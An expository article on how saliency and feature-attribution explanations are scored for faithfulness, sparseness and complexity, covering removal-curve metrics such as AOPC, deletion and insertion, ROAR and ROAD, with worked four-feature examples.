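# Faithfulness, sparseness and complexity as criteria for judging saliency explanations

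## Saliency explanations and the criteria they are scored on

A saliency explanation gives each input feature a number for how much it mattered to one prediction by a machine-learning model. The features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a review or the fields of a loan application. Data scientists use these explanations to check a model before deploying it. Customers and regulators may want them when a model was used in a decision, such as whether to grant a loan.

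An attribution method assigns a number to each feature, and the list of numbers is an attribution vector. A saliency map is a heatmap of these numbers drawn over an image.

Dozens of attribution methods exist, and they often explain the same prediction differently, so researchers score explanations against criteria. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour on a given input. Concentration is how much an explanation relies on only a few features, and researchers measure it under names such as sparseness and complexity. A metric is a formula for scoring a criterion, and one criterion can have many metrics.

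### Attribution vectors and baselines

A model $f$ maps $d$ input features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, to a single number, such as an image classifier's score for the class "dog". The attribution vector has one entry for each feature. In most methods, a positive entry means that the feature raised the score, and a negative entry means that it lowered it.

Most methods measure a feature's effect against a baseline, the value that replaces the feature when it is treated as removed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros for text models. Other common choices are the average of the training data and a blurred copy of the image. Many methods also satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the model's output on the input $x$ and its output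 on the baseline $x'$.

The choice of baseline can change the explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the Integrated Gradients method splits the credit evenly, returning (½, ½). With the baseline (1, 0), it returns (0, 1), because only the second feature differs from its baseline value. Each result is correct for its own baseline. *Beyond Faithfulness* (Boggust, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem with X-rays, where a fracture often appears as a black line. If the baseline is a black image, the fracture's pixels already equal the baseline, so Integrated Gradients gives them no importance.

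### The attribution methods in brief

The simplest method is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each feature. Input times gradient multiplies that rate by the feature's value. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a model of the capital that two investments yield in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is (1.05, 10) whatever the amounts, so the second investment has the better rate. If someone puts 100,000 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, input times gradient is (105,000, 10,000), which is how much of the final capital came from each, and most of it came from the first.

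A gradient at a single point misleads where the output has levelled off. For $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, an example from Sarpong and Commey, moving from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, yet the slope at 1 is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

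Here $g_i(t)$ is the gradient for feature $i$ at the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input.

For $1 - e^{-5x}$ the method recovers the full 0.993.

In the SHAP family, a feature's attribution is its Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory. This is the average amount the feature adds to the output, over every order in which the features could be added. The exact calculation needs $2^d$ evaluations for $d$ features, so KernelSHAP estimates the values by regression on a sample of feature subsets, TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees, and DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP use the internals of a neural network. LIME perturbs the input many times, fits a simple linear model to the outputs, and takes that model's coefficients as the attributions.

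Occlusion replaces one feature, or one patch of an image, with a baseline value and records how much the output falls. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) propagates the output score back through the network layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it. Grad-CAM works on convolutional image networks, usually at the last convolutional layer. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is a coarse map, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

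### Why researchers score explanations by formula

Krishna and colleagues, cited by Sarpong and Commey, compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that both put the features in the same order. Because the explanations differ, anyone who wants to use one of these methods has to choose between them.

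Attributions, unlike most machine learning outputs, normally have no known correct answer to be checked against. If people have labelled a photograph "dog", a classifier's output can be compared with that label. A person can also mark where the dog is, but not which pixels the network relied on, and anyone who already knew that would have little use for the explanation. Part of the difficulty is defining what counts as correct, as the two baselines for $x_1 x_2$ show. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) note in *Quantus*, a paper on a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, that the field has no universally accepted definition of a correct explanation.

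Researchers often evaluated saliency explanations by printing a few maps and arguing that the highlighted regions made sense. But a map can look right without showing what the model relied on, because viewers compare it with the evidence they would have used themselves. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass they stand on, a faithful map highlights the grass and looks wrong, while an unfaithful map that outlines the cow looks right.

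Sarpong and Commey describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of standard image classifiers with random values, destroying whatever the networks had learned. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals on the way back through the network, still produced maps that looked similar to those from the trained networks. Such maps can look convincing while carrying very little information about the model.

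Scoring by formula has become the more common practice. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta and colleagues found that 33% of the papers they reviewed relied on anecdotal evidence alone, while 58% used some quantitative evaluation. The purely anecdotal share shrank over the years. Many formulas need only the model, the input and the attribution vector, and a computer can apply them to thousands of explanations. The first release of Quantus that Hedström and colleagues described had 27 metrics in six groups.

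User studies are an expensive alternative to scoring explanations with a formula. *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposed metrics for choosing a few explanations to test in a user study. Such studies seem to be rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 0.7% of papers on explainable AI offer evidence from a human evaluation. In practice, the formula is usually the last test of an explanation, so it matters a good deal whether its criteria are the right ones.

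### The reasons for each criterion

Faithfulness is the easier criterion to justify. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that readers of an unfaithful explanation draw false conclusions about the model and may act on them. For example, a rejected loan applicant who believes that income was the problem, when the model relied on length of employment, will work on the wrong thing.

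Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez observe that the philosophers and psychologists they draw on hardly discuss faithfulness, because those scholars assume that the explanations they study are true. Machine learning researchers cannot assume this, since many of their explanations are approximations. LIME, for example, approximates the model it explains with a linear one.

The preference for explanations that concentrate on a few features needs more argument. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, reason that people cannot process much information at once. They also cite the philosophers Batterman and Rice, who argued for minimal explanations containing only relevant and representative features, and conclude that an explanation should use few features. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using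 Adversarial Training*, begin with a loan decision that customers, data scientists and regulators all want explained in simple terms. They note that quirks of the training data or procedure often give irrelevant features sizeable attributions, which rules out a short summary. The problem grows with the number of features. Boggust and colleagues mention medical records with thousands of entries, and gradient maps in which almost every pixel has some importance.

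There are two arguments for short explanations. The first is that readers have limited attention, which holds whatever the model is doing. The second is that an explanation should include only relevant features, which favours a short explanation only when few features are relevant. For a model that relies equally on a thousand features, only the first argument applies. A high concentration score could therefore mean that a method has removed noise or that it has left out features the model uses.

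Not every reader wants a short explanation. Subhash and colleagues contrast the loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The scientist knows the field well enough to discard false leads and may be happy to work through a long list. For the scientist, an omission is worse than a false lead because it could hide a discovery.

Bhatt and colleagues accept that an explanation using every feature may be faithful but too hard to understand. Boggust and colleagues go further and reject faithfulness as a productive goal for saliency methods. A printout of the model's weights would reflect the model more precisely than any heatmap, but would be far harder to interpret. On their account, a saliency map is an abstraction that must leave out information to be readable. This is a good argument against demanding completeness but a weaker one against demanding accuracy,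 since a map can omit some features and still be accurate about the ones it includes.

Robustness, another criterion, is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the model's output stays nearly the same.

### Names that do not match formulas

Subhash and colleagues complain that papers use one term for different quantities and different terms for one quantity. For example, Subhash and colleagues call concentration "compactness", while Boggust and colleagues call it "minimality".

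Hedström and colleagues include sparseness in a group of metrics they call "complexity". deel-ai's *API* documentation for the Xplique toolkit groups the two in the same way, as does *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists. The guide scores complexity once with the Gini index, a measure of inequality, and once with entropy, a measure of spread. A concentrated explanation has a high Gini index but a low entropy, so "higher complexity score" is ambiguous unless the reader knows which metric was used.

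The word "complexity" on its own has at least three formulas:

- Bhatt and colleagues use the entropy of the attributions' shares of the total.
- Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez use the number of attributions that are not zero. The toolkit *xai_evals* (2025) divides this number by the number of features and uses "sparseness" for the share of zeros, so that its two scores always add up to 1.
- Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also define an "effective complexity", the smallest number of top-ranked features that one must keep for the output to stay within a set tolerance.

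Even the definition of the last of these has changed. The Quantus version counts the attributions whose size exceeds a threshold, according to Ecosyste.ms' *quantus* entry. This needs only the attribution vector, whereas the original requires running the model, so an explanation could score well on one and badly on the other.

Quantus' *User guidelines* warn that a metric may not measure what its author claims, and give the example of entropy as a measure of complexity. Using each name for only one formula is safest: sparseness for the Gini index of the absolute attributions, entropy complexity for the entropy of their shares, and effective complexity for the original definition by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez. Concentration can then serve as the general term.

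### A four-feature example

A very small model is enough to make the metrics disagree. Let

$$f = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$$

with the input (1, 1, 1, 1) and a baseline of 0 for every feature. The output is 10, and on the baseline it is 0. Setting $x_1$ to 0 lowers the output by 4, whatever the other features are doing, and the same reasoning gives 3, 2 and 1 for the rest. Since the features do not interact and the slopes never change, this is as close to an undisputed answer as attribution gets.

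Three candidate explanations of that output are:

| Map | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 5.33 | 3 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 10 |

Most of the methods return map A. Ancona and colleagues proved that input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the standard form of LRP all give each feature its weight multiplied by its value when the model is linear and the baseline is zero.

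Map B keeps only the largest entry of map A. That entry is correct, but map B does not attribute 6 of the 10 units of output to any feature.

Map C is (16, 9, 4, 1)/3, obtained by squaring the entries of map A and rescaling them to add up to 10 again. It has the right order and total, but only the entry for $x_2$ is correct. It exaggerates the differences between features, giving the first sixteen times as much as the fourth when its true contribution is four times as large.

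## Measuring faithfulness by removing inputs

If an attribution vector ranks the features correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should change the model's output more than removing the others. Most faithfulness metrics in common use rely on this idea. But a model needs a complete input, so "removing" a feature means replacing it with another value, which can also affect the output.

### The removal curve

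The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Rank the features by attribution, from highest to lowest.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature with its baseline value and run the model on the altered input.
3. Replace the next feature as well, run the model again, and continue until every feature is at its baseline.
4. Plot the output against the fraction of features removed, and take the area under the curve.

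A small area means that the output fell early, which counts in the explanation's favour. Researchers usually average the area over many inputs.

In the four-feature model $f = 4x_1 + 3x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4$, map A ranks the features from $x_1$ down to $x_4$. Removing them in that order gives the outputs 10, 6, 3, 1 and 0. Each removal is a quarter of the way along the horizontal axis, so the area is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{10}{2} + 6 + 3 + 1 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) = 3.75$$

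No other order gives a smaller area, because each step takes away the largest contribution that is left.

Map C ranks the features in the same order as map A, so the two maps have identical curves and areas. A removal curve depends only on the ranking, so a method can exaggerate the differences between features by any amount without affecting its score.

Map B ranks $x_1$ first and ties the other three features, so its score depends on how the software breaks the tie:

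| Order of removal | Outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4$ (maps A and C, and map B at best) | 10, 6, 3, 1, 0 | 3.75 |
| $x_1, x_4, x_3, x_2$ (map B at worst) | 10, 6, 5, 3, 0 | 4.75 |
| $x_4, x_3, x_2, x_1$ (map A reversed) | 10, 9, 7, 4, 0 | 6.25 |

Breaking ties at random gives map B 4.25 on average. A sorting routine that leaves tied features in their stored order gives it 3.75, the same as map A, even though map B contains no information about three of the features. Such ties are common. Grad-CAM, for example, sets all negative values to zero, which can leave large parts of an image tied.

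Negative attributions raise a similar problem. Removing a feature that lowers the output makes the output rise. Ranking by signed value leaves such features until last, while ranking by absolute value may remove them early and push the curve up. Two papers can report different areas under the curve for the same explanation because they ranked the features differently.

### Pixel flipping and region perturbation

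The earliest version for images was pixel flipping, which Bach and colleagues used on images whose pixels had only two possible values. Each step switched one pixel to the other value. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the idea to colour photographs and called it region perturbation. Each of their steps replaces a block of 9 × 9 pixels with random values. They score the result by the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

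$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, $L$ is the number of steps, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all images. AOPC is the average fall in the output, so a higher value is better. For map A the falls are 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, so the AOPC is 6.

Samek and colleagues stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, because they cared only about the most relevant regions. The stopping point can affect how maps compare. If the four-feature test stops after one removal, maps A, B and C all have an AOPC of 2, and the features missing from map B never affect its score.

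Samek and colleagues compared three attribution methods on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. LRP had the highest AOPC on all three. Deconvolution, an older method that projects a network's activations back to the pixels, came second, and plain gradients came last. The lead over a random ordering was much smaller on the two datasets of scenes than on ImageNet photographs of objects. They explain that a cluttered scene has evidence for its class almost everywhere, so even a random order soon removes some. They also measured AOPC while a network was training, and it rose with the network's accuracy. AOPC can therefore rank methods on one model and one set of images, but a difference in AOPC between two models may have nothing to do with the explanations.

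Features can also be removed in reverse order, "least relevant first" (LeRF) instead of the usual "most relevant first" (MoRF). In LeRF order, a good ranking keeps the output high for as long as possible, so a larger area is better. Map A's LeRF area is 6.25, which is 2.5 more than its MoRF area. For a random ranking of these four features, the difference is zero on average, so some researchers use the gap between the two curves as a single score. MoRF mostly tests whether the top of the ranking is right, while LeRF mostly tests whether the features at the bottom are unimportant.

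### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced deletion and insertion, the two versions that are now standard for images. Deletion removes pixels in MoRF order and measures the area under the class-probability curve. Insertion starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in order of attribution, highest first, so a larger area is better. RISE is also the name of the paper's attribution method, which covers an image with random masks and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the class probability high.

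For map A, insertion gives the outputs 0, 4, 7, 9 and 10, with an area of 6.25. This equals the LeRF area because, with the same replacement values, restoring only the top $k$ pixels produces the same image as removing all the others. The insertion curve is therefore the LeRF curve read backwards.

Petsiuk and colleagues, however, use different replacements for the two metrics. For insertion, they start from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph, because restoring pixels onto a plain grey canvas creates sharp edges that can mislead the classifier. The first restored pixels might form an oval, for example, which the classifier might label a balloon. For deletion, they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

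These reasons are sensible, but they also show how much the replacement matters. Petsiuk and colleagues say the blurred canvas raised the insertion scores of all methods, and that the aim of deletion is "to fool the classifier as quickly as possible". But a grey patch can fool a classifier without removing anything it relied on.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), which introduced an attribution method called HSIC, argues that deletion is the better test. Deletion tests the top-ranked pixels on images that are still close to the original, while insertion tests them on images that are almost entirely baseline. In the paper's experiments on 1,000 ImageNet images, computing HSIC on finer grids gave sharper maps and better deletion scores, while coarser grids gave more spread-out maps and better insertion scores. Reporting only one of the two scores therefore favours a certain kind of map.

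### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Researchers who work on text usually ask the same two questions about a fixed set of words. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label, made the two resulting scores popular. In the notation of Subhash and colleagues, $S$ is the set of selected features and $S^c$ is all the others. $x_S$ is the input with only the features in $S$ kept and the rest set to baseline values. The scores are

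$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{S^c})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_S)$$

Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when the selected words are removed, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when only the selected words are left, so lower is better in this form.

Suppose an explanation of the four-feature model selects $x_1$ and $x_2$. Removing them leaves an output of 3, so comprehensiveness is 7. Keeping only these two gives an output of 7, so sufficiency is 3. The two scores add up to 10, the difference between the outputs on the input and on the baseline. They always add up to this difference when features do not interact, so in such a model sufficiency gives no information beyond comprehensiveness.

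When features do interact, the two scores diverge. Suppose a film review contains both "superb" and "excellent", and either word alone is enough for the model to call it positive. An explanation that selects only "superb" has perfect sufficiency, because that word preserves the output. Its comprehensiveness is zero, because "excellent" keeps the output positive when "superb" is removed. The reverse happens when the model needs two words together, such as "not" and "bad". An explanation that selects only "not" has high comprehensiveness, because removing that word changes the output completely, but no sufficiency, because the word alone doesn't preserve the output.

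Some papers count changes in the predicted label instead of changes in the output. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) sets comprehensiveness to 1 if removing the top $k$ words changes the label and to 0 if it does not. It sets sufficiency to 1 if the top $k$ words alone preserve the label, so higher is better for both. It averages the scores over all values of $k$, which avoids having to choose one length for every explanation. The drawback is that a fall in confidence from 99% to 51% has no effect on the scores, while a fall from 51% to 49% has the full effect.

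*ERASER* calls the measurement of faithfulness "a topic ripe for additional research". Most of these metrics are still in use. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) included pixel flipping, region perturbation, deletion, insertion and sufficiency in a large benchmark, where faithfulness metrics often ranked the same methods differently. The removal curve is also used to calculate effective complexity.

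### What to put in place of a removed feature

The usual replacements each have a weakness:

- **Zero** is simple, but it can mean something to the model. A black pixel may be evidence of a fracture, and a zero in a column of debts is good news for a loan applicant.
- **The average of the training data** is less extreme, but a grey patch in a photograph still has edges and a shape.
- **Blur** removes fine detail and leaves the broad colours and shapes, which may be what the model relies on.
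- **Random noise** removes almost everything, but it adds a texture that real photographs do not have.
- **A generated fill**, in which a second model paints in something plausible, looks the most natural. The second model may put back the evidence that the test was meant to remove, and its own errors affect the score.

With the first four, the altered input can be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data. Training adjusts a model to give correct outputs on realistic inputs but does little to constrain its outputs on other inputs. When a half-grey photograph of a dog gets a low score for "dog", the missing pixels may have been important, or the network may produce erratic outputs on half-grey photographs.

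Experiments by Samek and colleagues hint at how sensitive the scores are to images that differ from the training data. They tested one scene classifier on the dataset it was trained on and on another collection of scenes. Gradient maps initially beat a random ordering on the first dataset but did worse than random on the second, even though it contained ordinary, unaltered photographs. Samek and colleagues suggest that the network's gradients are unreliable away from its training data.

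One way to avoid relying on a single replacement is to average over many. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure a feature's importance by the expected error in the prediction when the feature's value is unknown:

$$\int \ell\big(f(x),\, f_i(v)\big)\, p(v)\, dv$$

Here $f_i(v)$ is the output when feature $i$ has the value $v$ and the other features keep their own values, $\ell$ measures the error, and $p(v)$ is how likely each value is. This removes the arbitrary baseline but still requires choosing $p$.

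Suppose a loan model uses an applicant's age and years of employment. Replacing each applicant's years of employment with a value drawn from all applicants will produce some 22-year-olds who have worked for thirty years. These inputs are impossible, but they show how the model uses that column. Drawing only from applicants of the same age keeps the inputs realistic, but a column closely tied to age then hardly varies, so it looks unimportant even if the model relies on it heavily. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". Much of the dispute over removal metrics is about this choice.

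### ROAR: removing and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed to make the altered images familiar to the model. In their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), an attribution method ranks the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance. The evaluator replaces the top 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The evaluator then repeats this for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, training five networks at each percentage to average out chance. If the method found the important pixels, the new networks should do badly.

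Their main argument for retraining comes from removing pixels at random. On ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, their network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when they removed 90% of the pixels. A network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the information needed to classify them, so lost information cannot explain the drop to 0.5%.

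In this test, Gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels on three datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of an image, was no better than random either. Two related methods did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the maps before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

Hooker and colleagues also tried the opposite test, keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest before retraining. All methods had similar scores, because a network can learn from almost any tenth of the pixels.

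### Whether ROAR measures the model or the data

The main objection to ROAR is that it never tests the model being explained. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on choosing better baselines, points out that AOPC measures one particular model, while ROAR measures a series of retrained ones and so is more an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

For the classifier that recognises cows by the grass, a faithful map highlights the grass. If an evaluator removes the grass and retrains, the new network learns to recognise the cow itself. Its accuracy barely falls, so ROAR gives the correct explanation a bad score.

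Hooker and colleagues accept that the evaluated model differs from the original, but defend the test by considering the possible results. If accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If it does not fall, either the original model did not use those pixels, in which case the bad score is deserved, or other pixels carried the same information. They think this redundancy is easy to spot because accuracy should drop sharply once the last redundant feature is removed, so they test several removal levels.

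The reply works best for comparing a method with a random ranking, which is how Hooker and colleagues mostly used it. It is a weaker defence of ROAR as a measure of faithfulness. In the cow example, accuracy falls only after the cow has been removed too, and a faithful map ranks the cow near the bottom. A sharp drop late in the curve would show that the data were redundant, but the map would still score badly.

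The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to check ROAR raise the same doubt. Each data point has 16 features, generated by

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

The label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. Only the first four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features depend on $z$. All 16 features share the random noise $\eta$, in proportions set by $d$. Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed these 12 without retraining, but when they retrained, it held steady until they began removing the informative features. They conclude that without retraining, the test makes a terrible ranking look good.

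But the formula allows another reading. The 12 features contain no information about $z$, but they do contain $\eta$, so a linear model can use them to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. For example, if one feature is signal plus noise and another is only noise, the best model takes the difference. A least-squares model trained on all 16 features will generally do this, so it relies on the 12, and removing them damages its predictions. The retrained model can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. In this case ROAR correctly identifies which features the task requires, but faithfulness concerns which features the original model used, and the test without retraining correctly identifies those.

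Retraining can distort the score in another way. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) used ROAR but pointed out that the positions of the missing pixels give the retrained network an extra clue.

### ROAD: filling in without retraining

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how large that clue is. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method marks the object, and the evaluator paints over it in grey. The retrained classifier can then read the answer from the position of the grey patch. Its accuracy stays high, so ROAR gives the good method a bad score.

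They express this in terms of mutual information, $I$, which is how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing, and $x'$ the image after filling in. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the class. The third is the information about the class that the mask would still add once the filled-in image is known. If the fill is a constant colour, the image already shows which pixels are missing, so the third term is zero and the score includes all the information the mask gives about the class.

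Rong and colleagues tested how much a mask can reveal by training a network on the masks alone, without pixel values. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For one method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full photographs. A score that is supposed to depend on the remaining pixels could therefore come almost entirely from the shape of the removed regions.

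Rong and colleagues fill in the missing pixels in a way that is hard to detect. Each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four side neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four corner neighbours. If the side neighbours have the value 0.9 and the corner neighbours 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.7. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, each one adds an equation, and a computer solves the equations together. They then add a little random noise to hide the regular pattern. Since the filled-in images look fairly normal, they also dropped the retraining, and named the method RemOve And Debias (ROAD).

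They tested eight attribution methods and compared the rankings by rank correlation, where 0 means no relation:

| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Neighbour fill |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad came last of four variants in MoRF order and first in LeRF order with the constant fill, but came first in both orders with the neighbour fill. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one method, while ROAR took 3,903 seconds.

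The last two rows are good evidence that retraining adds little once the fill is unobtrusive. This also weakens the objection about measuring a different model, because ROAD tests the original one. The first two rows are harder to interpret. Agreement between MoRF and LeRF shows that a large source of noise has been removed, but the two tests can still share a bias. Rong and colleagues also note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method might be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels.

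### Blurred maps and later remedies

ROAR and ROAD share a bias toward smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps did slightly better under ROAR than the paper's more detailed maps. The difference disappeared after the researchers smoothed their maps.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tested this systematically. They blurred the attribution maps of several methods with a standard filter that uses neither the model nor the image. The filter cannot add information about the model, so the blurred maps should not consistently score better on a sound metric. But blurring improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the average ROAD score in 78 of 81.

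The likely reason is the shape of what is removed. A network can infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing block. Song and colleagues compared two ways of removing half of each image at random on a dataset of bird photographs, neither of which used any knowledge of the model. Retrained networks had an accuracy of 71% when scattered pixels were missing and 28% when one rectangle was missing.

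This casts doubt on the original ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues compared every method with a random choice of scattered pixels, a baseline that a map with large, solid regions can easily beat. They noted that the two winning methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread over the image. Some of the winners' advantage may have come from removing solid regions. A random rectangle would have been a more demanding control.

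Song and colleagues also give a small proof that a map with no information about the model can score better than a perfectly faithful one. The input is two coin flips, and the label is the first. One model relies on the first flip and another on the second, and a faithful method ranks highest the flip that each model relies on. Removing the top-ranked flip then destroys the label information for the first model but not for the second. If both maps are replaced with a fixed one that always ranks the first flip higher, removing the top-ranked flip always destroys the label information. The ROAR score therefore improves, although the map is the same for both models. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how blurry each method's maps are alongside its ROAR or ROAD scores, and advise against ranking methods by these scores alone. They do not suggest giving up either measure.

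*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes a compromise between retraining the model and leaving it unchanged. The evaluator fine-tunes the original model, or trains it a little further, on inputs with randomly chosen parts masked. Because the masks are random, they contain no information about the class or any attribution method, and the same fine-tuned model can be used to test every method. The removal step also includes random masking, so that the test inputs resemble the fine-tuning inputs. To check the procedure, the researchers degraded good explanations by known amounts, and *F-Fidelity* ranked them by quality more accurately than earlier metrics did.

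Fine-tuning the model on masked inputs deals with unfamiliar inputs and leaking masks using much less computation than ROAR. It does not fully answer the objection about testing a different model, because it trains the model to work with missing features, perhaps by relying on others that it used to ignore. The change is presumably smaller than with training from scratch, but an evaluator would have to check that the fine-tuned model still uses the same features as the original.

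### Coarse maps and single pixels

Removing pixels one at a time suits some attribution methods better than others. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP calculate a separate number for each pixel. Grad-CAM typically calculates a 7 × 7 grid of numbers and enlarges it to cover an input of 224 × 224 pixels, so 50,176 pixels are ranked using 49 numbers. Within each cell of the grid, the order of the pixels comes from the enlargement, not from the model. A metric that removes or alters individual pixels therefore largely tests the enlargement when it is applied to Grad-CAM.

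Caicedo, De La Hoz and Alférez (2026), in *NObSP*, encountered this when comparing four methods that produce coarse maps. All four scored close to zero on a metric that perturbs individual pixels, so they removed square patches instead, ranked by average attribution. For the larger images, the patches were 32 pixels on a side, which is also the size of one Grad-CAM cell on a 224-pixel image. With patches, the four methods averaged between 0.582 and 0.614, where higher is better, and Grad-CAM scored highest.

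Patches have the opposite drawback for detailed maps. If LRP marks a thin outline, averaging over a 32-pixel square mixes it with the background, and the score no longer depends on whether LRP found the right pixels. Comparing a coarse method with a detailed one therefore requires either choosing a patch size that favours one of them or reporting scores at several sizes.

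## Measuring faithfulness by matching attributions to output changes

Removal curves use only the order of the attributions, so they cannot distinguish map A from map C. Other metrics also use the values, treating each attribution as a prediction. If a word has an attribution of 4, removing it should lower the output by 4 or, less strictly, by twice as much as removing a word with an attribution of 2. The evaluator alters the input many times and compares the predicted changes with the changes in the model's output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call this kind of test "correspondence".

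### Faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate

Bhatt and colleagues defined faithfulness correlation, which has four steps:

1. Choose a subset size $n$ and draw $n$ features at random.
2. Add up their attributions.
3. Replace those features with baseline values and record how far the output falls.
4. Repeat for many subsets and calculate the correlation between the sums and the falls.

In symbols, with $a_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$ and $x_{S^c}$ for the input without the features in $S$,

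$$\mathrm{corr}_{|S|=n}\left(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S^c})\right)$$

This is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. An explanation therefore scores higher when larger attribution sums go with steadily larger falls in the output.

The faithfulness estimate is older and simpler. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, removed features, measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated the drops with the features' attributions. The network they proposed adds up one term per feature or learned concept, so they could remove a term by setting its coefficient to zero. Most other models need a baseline value to replace the removed feature. The Quantus version removes one feature at a time by default. Its documentation lists the default correlation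 measure as Spearman's, which compares ranks, so with this setting only the order of the attributions affects the score.

Subset size does not affect faithfulness correlation when features do not interact and the evaluator tries every subset of that size. In the four-feature example, Map B scores 0.77 whether the evaluator removes one, two or three features at a time. In practice the size matters because features interact and large inputs have too many subsets to try them all.

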